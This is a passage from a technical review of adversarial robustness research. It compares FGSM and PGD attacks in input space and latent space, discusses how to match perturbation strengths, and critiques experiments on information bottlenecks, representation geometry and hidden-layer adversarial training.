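Suppose that the two distortions are equal. Rearranging gives

$$I(\tilde Z;Y) - I(g(\tilde X);Y) = I(X;Y) - I(\tilde X;Y) \ge 0 .$$

The inequality holds because altering an image should not add information about its label. The latent attack therefore leaves at least as much label information as the input attack, which is the basis for the theorem's claim that latents are more robust.

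The theorem's result depends mostly on how distortion is defined. $D_{latent}$ is measured from the clean image, but $D_{input}$ is measured from the image after the attack has already damaged it. Suppose the clean image carries 1 bit of information about the label, the input attack reduces this to 0.7, and the encoder loses another 0.2, leaving 0.5. $D_{input}$ counts only the 0.2 bits lost in the encoder. A latent attack with the same distortion leaves 0.8 bits, so by the theorem the latent space is more robust by 0.3 bits, which is exactly the information the input attack destroyed before encoding. If both losses were counted from the clean image, equal distortion would leave equal information, and the latent space would have no advantage.

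Zhang and colleagues apply the same argument to two layers of a network and conclude that deeper splits are safer. This conclusion has the same problem.

The inequality also assumes a Markov chain from $Y$ to $X$ to $\tilde X$, meaning that the attacked image depends on the label only through the original image. FGSM with the correct label breaks this chain. In an extreme case, annotators label a single blurred digit 3 half the time and 8 half the time. The image carries no information about which label it received, but the perturbation for a 3 differs from the one for an 8, so the attacked image reveals the label completely, which is another instance of label leaking. The right-hand side of the formula is then −1 bit. This problem does not affect the ImageNet experiments, because the network classified every test image correctly, so the label was the network's own prediction and therefore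 a function of the image.

More importantly, the experiments do not test the theorem. They use the same nominal epsilon in both spaces, while the theorem assumes equal distortion in bits. Multiplying a latent representation by 10 leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged but makes a perturbation of fixed epsilon ten times weaker. Mutual information alone therefore cannot determine which of two attacks at epsilon 0.01 does more damage.

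Mutual information is also a questionable measure of robustness. If an attack made a two-label classifier wrong on every image, accuracy would be zero, but the classifier's answers would still carry a full bit of information about the label, because flipping each answer would give the correct label.

A separate theorem, about compression, puts robustness at an ideal value minus a term of order $|Z||Y|/\sqrt{n}$, where $|Z|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of possible latent vectors and labels, and $n$ is the number of data points. The term comes from a bound on the error of estimating mutual information from a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that adversarial examples push a network towards the bottom of that range, and the result does not include epsilon. The term can also be far larger than the information in the label. For 20 on/off latent units, which have about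 a million possible states, 1,000 labels and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the term is roughly 930,000 before any constant factor, while the label contains at most 10 bits.

### The MNIST sweep in different units

The best evidence on units comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and ran L-infinity PGD on the image and on the output of the second layer at ten values of epsilon. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their accuracies by linear interpolation.

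| Epsilon | Accuracy, input attack | Accuracy, latent attack | Latent epsilon that matches the input attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 0.025 | 1.24 |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 0.037 | 1.23 |
| 0.04 | 88.8% | 93.4% | 0.050 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 78.6% | 88.6% | 0.061 | 1.22 |
| 0.06 | 56.4% | 80.0% | 0.077 | 1.29 |
| 0.07 | 31.6% | 68.0% | 0.092 | 1.32 |

The latent curve is nearly the input curve stretched along the epsilon axis by a factor between 1.2 and 1.3, although at an epsilon of 0.07 the latent representation seems more than twice as robust. Multiplying the encoder's outputs by 0.8 and the next layer's weights by 1.25 would put the two curves almost on top of each other without changing any of the network's predictions.

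Measuring the perturbations in standard deviations might even reverse the order of the two curves. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second layer normalises its activations and passes them through a ReLU, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.58 if the learned scale and shift stayed near their starting values. The input curve would then reach 50% at 0.20 standard deviations and the latent curve at 0.14. Training changes those scales, so this is only an illustration, but the published figures don't rule out a reversal.

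Zhang and colleagues also used five methods to estimate the mutual information between latents and labels. All five estimates fell as epsilon rose, and they were almost always higher under latent attacks than under input attacks. The two upper bounds ranged from 5 to 28 nats, but a label with ten possible values carries at most 2.3 nats, so these bounds are too loose to support any conclusion. The three lower bounds agree better with each other and follow the same pattern as the accuracies.

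### Latent vectors decoded back into images

Attacks through a generative model avoid part of the unit problem because the model's latent space has a known distribution. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, used this to define "latent space performance metrics". They trained one generative model per class, with standard normal latent vectors, and measured a separate classifier's performance on the decoded images.

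The simplest metric is accuracy on images that the model has generated or reconstructed. Next comes accuracy under random latent noise, which they add to a latent vector $l$ by

$$l' = \frac{l + \epsilon\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}, \qquad \delta \sim N(0, I).$$

Dividing by the square root keeps the variance at 1, so even a lot of noise produces a typical latent vector of the same class and, in principle, a plausible image. The adversarial metrics replace the random noise with a perturbation found by PGD and measure the perturbation's size as $\|\Delta l\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latent coordinates. On this scale, an ordinary latent vector has a length of about 1. The MNIST model has 64 latent coordinates, so a scaled size of 0.5 is a Euclidean length of 4.

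The attack follows the gradient divided by its length, not the gradient's sign, so it is not FGSM. PGD starts with a loose limit of 2.5 on the perturbation's size, finds a perturbation that fools the classifier, and restarts with the size of that perturbation as the new limit. The smallest successful size, averaged over many images, is the latent equivalent of the average smallest successful epsilon on raw inputs.

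Buzhinsky and colleagues compared five classifiers on each of three tasks: MNIST digits, the gender of people in CelebA photographs, and photographs of bedrooms and churches. Two of the five were trained on images with visible random noise, which made them much more robust in pixel space. On the bedrooms and churches, a noise-trained classifier was less accurate than one trained briefly in the ordinary way (93.5% versus 98.0%), but the smallest L2 perturbation of the pixels that fooled it was 5.4 times as large on average.

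Robustness in the generative latent space correlated with ordinary accuracy but not with pixel-space robustness. This is probably because the decoder turns a perturbed latent vector into another picture of the same class, and ordinary test error roughly measures mistakes on new pictures of a class. However, the smallest latent perturbations that fooled the pixel-robust classifiers changed the decoded image more than those that fooled the other classifiers, both in pixel distance and to the eye.

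Five classifiers per task is a small sample for inferring an association. Buzhinsky and colleagues also acknowledge that the decoded images of bedrooms and churches were often poor, so the generator may have caused some of the errors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat latent-space and input-space robustness as measures of the same property.

*Latent Transfer Attack* tests whether decoded perturbations also fool models that the attacker has never seen. It runs 150 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, against one classifier and then tests the decoded image on others. The table gives success rates averaged over nine classifiers, including the one attacked during optimisation. The middle column shows the best of seven competing attacks, and GI-FGSM is an iterative variant of FGSM that works on pixels.

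| Source classifier | Latent attack | Best competitor | GI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 52.2% |
| ResNet152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 64.3% |
| VGG16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 56.8% |

The latent attack's advantage was largest on vision transformers, whose design differs most from that of the source networks. When attacks made on ResNet50 were tested on the transformer ViT-B/16, the latent attack succeeded on 71.3% of images and the best competitor on 49.5%. The latent attack did worse than a competitor on some convolutional networks. From ResNet50 to VGG16, it succeeded on 92.8% of images and P2FA on 98.2%. *Latent Transfer Attack* attributes the advantage to the decoder, which turns small latent changes into smooth changes across the picture instead of fine texture.

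The latent attack had two other advantages, however. It averaged its loss over random resizing and cropping, which prepares a perturbation for other classifiers' preprocessing. Its pixel limit of 16 levels was also soft, so the attack could exceed it and incur a penalty of ten times the average excess, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If every pixel exceeded the limit by 4 levels, the penalty would be 0.16, which a modest rise in cross-entropy would outweigh. The figures therefore compare complete attacks and don't isolate the effect of working in a latent space. They also don't measure how robust any classifier's own latent representation is, because every target classifier received an image.

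### Few sweeps with FGSM on encoder outputs

Papers that run FGSM on an encoder's output at several values of epsilon are hard to find, even among those from 2025 and 2026 that use both FGSM and an encoder. Some of these, such as *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026), attack only the input. Even Zhang and colleagues give FGSM results for only one network at one epsilon.

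*SignDeepSC* (2026) comes closer, adding FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations to the signal that a text encoder transmits. It trains one of the competing defences at an epsilon of 0.1 and tests its models at 0.7. Its PGD starts from a random point and takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so each coordinate can move at most $\epsilon$ within a range $2\epsilon$ wide. If the gradient keeps its sign, coordinates end an average of $0.75\,\epsilon$ from their original values, compared with $\epsilon$ under FGSM, so this PGD would be the weaker attack on a nearly linear loss.

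*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses the attack as a defence, with a helper adding a perturbation to the transmitted representation to confuse an eavesdropper. PGD produced a wider gap than FGSM between the intended receiver's accuracy and the eavesdropper's. The experiment treats the number of PGD steps as a measure of perturbation strength, but more steps search the same set of allowed perturbations more thoroughly without enlarging it. With a small latent dimension, extra steps soon stopped helping.

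*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) uses a trained noise generator instead of FGSM, but its measure of perturbation strength is useful here. It limits the noise's power relative to the average power of the latent representation, because a receiver's energy monitor would detect much stronger noise. For an FGSM step of size $\epsilon$, this ratio is $20\log_{10}(\epsilon/r)$ decibels, where $r$ is the root mean square of the latent values. An epsilon of 0.01 is −34 decibels if $r$ is 0.5, and −54 if $r$ is 5.

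### Matching the strengths

Comparing attacks in the two spaces requires a rule for matching a latent epsilon to an input epsilon. The toy cat classifier shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its encoder computes $z_1 = 3x_1 + 2x_4$ and $z_2 = 2x_2 + x_3$, and an input-space step of 0.1, without clipping, lowers the score from 0.32 to −0.48. If pixels vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, five rules give the following latent steps.

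| Rule for matching an input epsilon of 0.1 | Step in $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Score after latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same nominal epsilon | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Same number of standard deviations | 0.36 and 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Same noise power relative to signal power | 0.39 and 0.39 | −0.46 |
| Same first-order rise in loss | 0.40 and 0.40 | −0.48 |
| Smallest latent box that contains every effect of the input step | 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.68 |

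The latent representation looks much more robust than the input under the rule in the first row and less robust under the rule in the last row. Standard deviations are a sensible default for comparing encoders. Relative power suits an attacker on a radio link, but adding a constant to every latent value, and correcting for it in the head, changes the latent representation's power without changing any prediction. Matching the first-order rise in loss, using the exchange rate from the previous section, makes the attacks equal at small epsilons by construction. The comparison therefore can't show which space is more fragile, but any gap at larger epsilons reflects curvature. The containing box can be used to test whether latent attacks cause errors that no input attack of the given size could.

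A fair protocol states one of these rules in advance. Applied to the ResNet152-fc experiment of Zhang and colleagues, it would run as follows.

1. Name the layer. They do: the attack falls on the compressed output of the third of the network's five blocks. A full description would also cover ReLUs and clipping.
2. Report the latent scale. They give no standard deviations. One forward pass over the 1,000 images would supply estimates.
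3. Match the strengths. They use the same nominal epsilon. If pixels had a standard deviation of 0.25 and latent values one of 2, an input epsilon of 0.01 would correspond to a latent epsilon of 0.08, and the published comparison would have given the latent attack an eighth of its fair strength. With a latent standard deviation of 0.05, the matching epsilon would be 0.002 and the published latent attack would have been five times too strong.
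4. Sweep both spaces. FGSM needs a grid here instead of a single point, with values well below 0.003, because L-infinity PGD on this network's inputs already succeeds 86.4% of the time there. The latent grid should continue until the curve falls to chance or the outlier test from the previous section flags most of the vectors.
5. Add random noise of the same size. Moving each coordinate up or down by epsilon at random would show how many errors come from the size of the step alone. They include no such control, and without one a latent curve that falls at a large epsilon is hard to interpret.
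6. Run PGD and one attack that needs no gradients, in both spaces and at every matched pair of strengths. They went further than most here, and N-Attack's 61.8% against PGD's 19.6% is the reason to insist on it. The corrected count described earlier should pool the successes of all the attacks.

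## Experiments that attack the input and measure the latent representation

Many researchers run FGSM on the raw input and record how the latent representation changes. This avoids two of the difficulties with latent-space FGSM, because epsilon keeps its usual unit, pixel levels, and every perturbed latent vector comes from an image the network could receive. Some of these experiments measure how far the latent representation moves, while others compress it and test whether the compression protects the prediction.

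### Measures of a shift

Write $h_i$ for the latent representation of clean image $i$ and $h_i'$ for that of the same image after the attack. Ismalej and colleagues use three measures. The first is normalised displacement, the average distance that the attack moves a point, divided by the typical distance between two clean points:

$$d_{norm} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - h_i'\|_2}{\text{median}_{i,j}\,\|h_i - h_j\|_2}.$$

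Multiplying all of a network's activations by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so it can compare networks whose latent spaces have different scales.

Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of attacked points whose clean original is still among their ten closest clean points. It doesn't depend on scale either.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the set of clean points with the set of attacked points. It uses a similarity score, $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|_2^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the clean set, plus the average within the attacked set, minus twice the average between them. It is zero when the two sets are identical. MMD does not depend on which attacked point came from which clean image, so an attack that swapped the positions of the 3s and the 8s would leave it near zero while making the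 network misclassify all of them.

None of these measures accounts for where the decision boundary is. Suppose each latent representation is a single number. Two images of class A are at 0 and 2, two of class B are at 10 and 12, and the boundary is at 6. The median distance between clean points is 9. The table compares two attacks, using only the closest clean point for recovery.

| | Every point moves by 3 | Only the second point moves, by 4.5 |
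|---|---|---|
| Attacked points | 3, 5, 13, 15 | 0, 6.5, 10, 12 |
| Normalised displacement | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Recovery | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |

The first attack scores worse on both geometric measures but does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy and geometry can therefore rank two networks differently even when both are measured correctly.

### Forty-eight small networks

Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 networks on 1,000 MNIST digits each. Every network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and the measurements were taken at the second. Three networks had normal training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination. The attacks are FGSM and two steps along the gradient itself, derived in an earlier section, one scaled by the gradient's L2 norm and the other by its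 L-infinity norm. FGSM and the L-infinity-normalised step use epsilons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. The L2-normalised step uses budgets from 0.125 to 2.

The usual test scores each defended network against the attack it trained on. The network trained on the L-infinity-normalised step looks best by that test, but it is the worst of the defended networks at the three highest budgets when measured by displacement and recovery, averaged over all three attacks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. Their results at 32 levels, where the gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, show why the rankings reverse.

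| Training | Gap, own attack | Gap, FGSM | Displacement, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0.856 | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.206 |
| L2-normalised step | 0.398 | 0.412 | about 0.25 |
| L-infinity-normalised step | 0.173 | 0.721 | 0.300 |

The third displacement is an estimate from the unnormalised figure. When all the networks are tested with FGSM, they rank in the same order by accuracy as by displacement. The network trained on the L-infinity-normalised step also has the largest gap of the three defended networks under each of the other two attacks, at 8, 16 and 32 levels and the matching L2 budgets. So most of the disagreement comes from comparing an easy test with a hard one. The L-infinity-normalised step does far less damage than FGSM at the same epsilon, even to the undefended network, so a network trained on it is bound to score well when tested on it.

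Ismalej and colleagues also measured the perturbations after clipping, so the attacks can be compared at similar L2 lengths. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the undefended network lost, with the nominal epsilon in brackets.

| L2 length of the step | FGSM | L-infinity-normalised | L2-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 to 0.19 | 3.9 (2 levels) | 5.5 (8 levels) | 6.6 (0.25) |
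| 0.32 to 0.38 | 8.7 (4 levels) | 12.7 (16 levels) | 16.8 (0.5) |
| 0.64 to 0.76 | 23.2 (8 levels) | 38.0 (32 levels) | 46.4 (1.0) |

FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks for a given step length, as the theory predicts. The other two move an image in the same direction before clipping and differ only in step length. At each budget, the L-infinity-normalised step is about 43% as long as the L2-normalised one, so the network trained with it had a weaker version of the L2 defence rather than a distinct one. This is probably why that network falls between the undefended network and the L2-trained one in the table for 32 levels.

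### What remains of the disagreement

Part of the difference between the accuracy and displacement results is real. At 32 levels, training on the L-infinity-normalised step recovers 16% of the accuracy that an undefended network loses to FGSM, but removes 28% of the displacement. Training on FGSM recovers 62% of the lost accuracy and removes 50% of the displacement. The percentages can differ because accuracy depends only on whether digits cross the decision boundary, while displacement is an average distance. If training reduces a typical digit's shift from three times the distance to the boundary to twice that distance, displacement falls by a third but the digit is still misclassified.

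The size of the geometric effects also depends on whether they are measured in the raw activations or in a reduced layout. For their main results, Ismalej and colleagues first reduced the 64 activations to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which links nearby points in a graph, runs a random walk over it, and places the points so that distances reflect the walk. Under FGSM at 16 levels, 25% of the undefended network's attacked digits have their original among their ten nearest neighbours in the three-dimensional layout, compared with about 87% in the raw activations. Placing a thousand digits in three dimensions crowds them together, so a small shift puts many other digits between an attacked digit and its original.

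The layout also links the two versions of each image with strength $\exp(-(d_i/\sigma)^2)$, where $d_i$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$ is the average of those distances for the attack in question. A pair at the average distance therefore gets a strength of about 0.37 whether the attack is weak or strong, and this scaling removes part of the difference between budgets before it is measured. The networks keep the same order in the raw activations, where MMD under FGSM at 32 levels is 0.034 for the undefended network, 0.017 and 0.015 for the two trained on gradient steps, and 0.009 for the one trained on FGSM.

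The significance test for MMD is harder to defend. It shuffles the labels "clean" and "attacked" 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled clouds differ at least as much as the real ones. Ismalej and colleagues read a p-value near 1 as a sign that the representation is essentially unchanged. But the test treats the clouds as independent samples, when each attacked point starts from a clean one, so the clouds are more alike than two random halves would be. At 4 levels, FGSM lowers the undefended network's accuracy by 8.7 points, yet the average p-value on its raw activations is 0.918. Swapping the labels only within each pair would be fairer.

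I would not follow the suggestion that geometry gives an "attack-agnostic" benchmark.

The measured displacement depends on the perturbation, so if FGSM misses the harmful perturbations, the experiment measures the shift caused by a harmless one. All the tests here use single-step attacks, and the network with the best geometry was trained on FGSM examples, which can cause catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracy is 53% under FGSM at 32 levels, well below its clean accuracy of 86%. This is evidence against full catastrophic overfitting, but only a test with PGD could settle the question. The networks are also tiny, and with 1,000 training images they reach only about 90% accuracy on clean digits.

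### Correlation between clean and attacked representations

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, used a different measure on larger networks, ResNet50 classifiers for CIFAR-10. They attacked batches of 128 images and compared the clean and attacked representations by canonical correlation. This method reduces each set of activations to its main directions, then finds the weighted sums of one set that correlate best with weighted sums of the other. An average correlation of 1 means a linear transformation turns one set into the other. If an attack shifted every latent vector by the same amount in the same direction, the correlation would stay at 1, even if the normalised displacement were large.

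The table gives average correlations for a normally trained network and two networks trained on PGD examples. The L2 lengths are upper limits, calculated from epsilon and the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image (3,072).

| Attack and epsilon | L2 length | Normal training | L2 PGD training | L-infinity PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 version, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| PGD, L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.686 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
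| FGSM, 0.025 | 1.4 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.837 |
| PGD, L-infinity, 0.025 | 1.4 | 0.587 | 0.751 | 0.822 |
| FGSM, 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.411 |

Garaev and colleagues conclude that L-infinity attacks disturb representations most and are harder to resist, but this may be because their L-infinity perturbations were much larger in L2 norm. For successful FGSM perturbations at epsilon 0.03, they found that the ratio of L2 norm to largest change was between about 40 and 55. This puts the L2 norm between 1.2 and 1.7, compared with 0.25 for the L2 attacks. The ratios support their claim that the customary epsilons are too loose, but they also mean that the correlations compare long L-infinity steps with short L2 steps. At similar L2 norms on MNIST, the signed step was weaker.

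Comparing FGSM with PGD is more informative because both attacks have the same perturbation limit. On the normally trained network, the correlations are 0.618 for FGSM and 0.587 for PGD at an epsilon of 0.025. At the slightly larger epsilon of 0.03, FGSM made that network misclassify 36% of the images and PGD 96%. Two attacks can therefore disturb a representation to a similar degree even though one causes nearly three times as many errors. Apparently, more of the change PGD makes goes toward crossing the decision boundary.

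In the last row, at about 64 levels, the defended networks' representations correlate less with the clean ones than the undefended network's do. The perturbation may be too strong there for this ordering to be meaningful. With only 128 images, even unrelated sets of activations would show some correlation, and without a figure for that baseline it is hard to know how far 0.35 is above it.

Garaev and colleagues also report that L-infinity adversarial training brings images closer to the decision boundary, but their own results are inconsistent on this. The average L2 distance to the boundary falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for ResNet18 but rises from 0.17 to 1.18 for ResNet50.

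### A filter that hides the gradient

Misleading gradients can also produce a striking geometry. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a fixed filter in front of three image classifiers. The filter smooths the image by simulating a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel, that exchange current with their neighbours for 300 milliseconds. They trained and tested the classifiers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The last two columns are for networks that were also trained on images with random black and white specks.

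| Network behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, noise training | PGD, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Inception v3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Simpler filters, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy at around 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. Yue and colleagues then plotted the network's predictions on a plane through each image, with the gradient as one axis. Only the network with the retinal filter had a closed, roughly circular region of correct predictions around the image, and this region kept its shape through 100 PGD steps. They suggest that the filter puts each image at the bottom of a deep well.

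Two of the noise-trained networks do better under PGD than under FGSM, which is one of the warning signs listed earlier. In these tests, gradients did not pass through the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and let gradients through, FGSM and PGD succeeded, the perturbations looked like those for an unprotected network, and the circular region disappeared. They accept that the filter probably masks the true gradient. The circular region showed the directions that an attacker with the wrong gradient would try.

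Yue and colleagues point out that the brain sends no such feedback from the cortex to the retina. An attacker who knows the filter can still differentiate it, though the lack of feedback may matter for how a visual system learns.

### Compressing the representation

An information bottleneck is a layer trained to keep what predicts the label $Y$ and discard the rest of the input $X$. Training maximises $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(Z;X)$, where $Z$ is the latent representation and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit $Z$ retains about $X$. Researchers hope the layer also discards adversarial perturbations.

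In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) tested this at TU Wien with image classifiers of three depths. A shallow bottleneck replaces the first layers with an encoder light enough to run on a phone. A deep bottleneck sits just before the final layer and compresses far more, to 0.03 bits per pixel on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.57 for the shallow one. They expected the deep bottleneck to protect better because more layers could filter the image first.

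*Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks* (Szabó, 2024), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, reports the same experiments in more detail and gives the epsilon that the paper leaves out. Epsilon is 8 levels, the default in the software they used, except on MNIST, where it is 32. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost under FGSM. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

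| Dataset and network | No bottleneck, paper | Shallow, paper | Deep, paper | Shallow, thesis | Deep, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 24.7 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 55.8 | 48.6 | 51.8 | 42.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
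| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 66.2 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 47.9 |

Both kinds of bottleneck lose much less than the plain network in every comparison, but the deep bottleneck's advantage over the shallow one is less certain. Across three datasets, including one of small ImageNet images, the deep bottleneck loses less in eight of nine comparisons in the paper, all except ResNet-101 on SVHN. In the thesis it loses less in only five of nine, one of them by 0.04 points. On MNIST, the thesis reports smaller losses for the shallow bottleneck at every network depth, 4 to 6 points against 13 to 19. The two documents agree on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 but differ by as much as 18 points elsewhere, so the effect of bottleneck depth under FGSM is best treated as unsettled.

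A larger problem with the comparison is that, as Szabó states, the attacks used only the plain networks' gradients, and the bottleneck networks received those same images. The plain network therefore faced a white-box attack, while the bottleneck networks faced a transferred one. Some of the 26 to 35 points that a bottleneck seems to preserve in the first row would appear for any second network, with or without compression. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar gap between two copies of Inception v3, though it was only about 13 points.

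Transfer is also a good explanation for an odd pattern in the results. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error, is stronger than FGSM against the plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lowers its accuracy by 87.0 points. But it lowers the accuracy of the bottleneck networks by only 7.8 and 6.8 points, much less than FGSM does. Furutanpey and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks resist intense changes to a few important pixels better than faint changes to many. Their explanation fits JSMA, an attack that alters about a fifth of the values, but Szabó found that the Carlini-Wagner attack alters more than 90% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

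An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the plain network's decision boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will usually still classify the image correctly. FGSM always uses the full perturbation size allowed, even when a smaller change would be enough. For ResNet-101 on the small ImageNet pictures, the average L2 size was 3.43 for FGSM and 0.17 for Carlini-Wagner. The FGSM perturbation is about twenty times as large, which makes it much more likely to fool the second network too.

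The direction computed from the plain network, and not just the perturbation's size, still matters after compression. Szabó added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the CIFAR-10 images, which is about four fifths of the FGSM perturbation's typical size if both use the scale from 0 to 1. The noise lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks with bottlenecks by about 1.3 points, compared with 40 to 49 for FGSM. One would expect this difference if adversarial perturbations alter patterns that really do predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, since a bottleneck learns to keep those patterns.

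A fair test would compute FGSM from each bottleneck network's own gradients. But the bottleneck rounds its activations, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would have to substitute a smooth approximation or add an attack that needs no gradients.

Furutanpey and colleagues ran one attack aimed at the bottleneck. It changes an MNIST image until its latent representation resembles that of a chosen target, here a "1", and it penalises the size of the change instead of fixing epsilon. The test set contains 1,135 real 1s. The plain ResNet-18 classified 927 images as 1s and the version with a deep bottleneck classified 1,802 as 1s, while their accuracies fell to 61.6% and 52.3%. For ResNet-101 the counts were 448 and 1,641, although the bottleneck version was slightly more accurate (34.7% against 33.2%). According to Szabó's account of the procedure, the attack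 was optimised against the bottleneck network. If the plain network received the same images, then in both experiments the network that supplied the gradients did worse.

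## Training with signed perturbations of hidden layers

Adversarial training can perturb a network's hidden layers as well as its input, and the first two papers to try this disagreed about whether it helps. Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and replaced the examples as the network learned. Test error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they made examples from each layer's outputs and used them to train all the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than those for the input, although the paper describes this as an initial observation.

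*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that, with FGSM, perturbing the inputs usually worked better than perturbing hidden layers in networks whose activations have no upper limit. When hidden layers were perturbed, training made their activations very large, so the perturbation became negligible by comparison. Training on perturbed inputs lowered a large maxout network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

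### Larger activations instead of robustness

The earlier example had a latent representation with 64 coordinates, head weights of $\pm 0.1$ and a score of 2. The table shows what happens to it if training against a latent epsilon of 0.25 multiplies the activations by some factor and divides the head's weights by the same factor.

| Factor | Shift from latent FGSM | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
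|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.147 |

The loss without an attack is 0.127, so a tenfold increase in the activations removes almost all of the attack's effect. All three networks are still equally easy to fool by perturbing the pixels. Weight decay can slow the growth of the activations, since the encoder needs larger weights to produce larger activations. Input-space training doesn't have this problem because the network can't change the range of the pixels.

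Sigmoid activations stay between 0 and 1, which may explain why hidden perturbations worked for Szegedy and colleagues. In a model whose units also saturate, Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the hidden layers did about as well as perturbing the input. They also tried rotating the hidden vector instead of adding to it. A rotation by a fixed angle moves a long vector further than a short one, so larger activations don't make the perturbation relatively smaller. Maxout networks trained successfully this way, but the effect on clean accuracy was much weaker than with additive input perturbations.

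Perturbing the final hidden layer caused underfitting. Only a linear layer and a softmax come after it, and a linear function can't stay constant around each training point while giving different answers to different points. The best results from training with perturbed hidden layers never involved perturbing this one.

### Fixing the scale of word embeddings

A word can't change by a small amount, so gradient attacks on text usually perturb its embedding, the vector of learned numbers that represents the word in the network. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained classifiers this way. They expected the embeddings to grow during training, and prevented it by standardising each embedding $v_k$:

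$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - E(v)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(v)}},$$

where the mean and variance weight each word by how often it occurs. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten now changes nothing, and epsilon is in standard deviations.

The perturbation is a single step along the gradient divided by its L2 norm, so it isn't FGSM. Epsilon limits the L2 norm of the change to the whole text. The average review in the IMDB film review dataset has 239 words, each with an embedding of 256 numbers, so its standardised vector has an L2 norm of about $\sqrt{239 \times 256} \approx 247$. An epsilon of 5, which worked well, is about 2% of that.

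On IMDB, the test error was 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random perturbations and 6.21% with adversarial ones, so most of the gain came from the direction of the perturbation. Standardising the embeddings didn't help by itself, since ordinary training without it had an error of 7.33%. A variant that needs no labels, because it perturbs the text to change the model's predicted probabilities, reached 5.91% using 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

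Adversarial training also increased the cosine distance between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" from 0.361 to 0.463. A language model tends to place these words close together because they fit into the same sentences, but a small change that turned one into the other would reverse a review's meaning.

Miyato and colleagues recommend the method only for improving accuracy on ordinary text. They make no claim about security, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer.

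### Stored gradients at every layer

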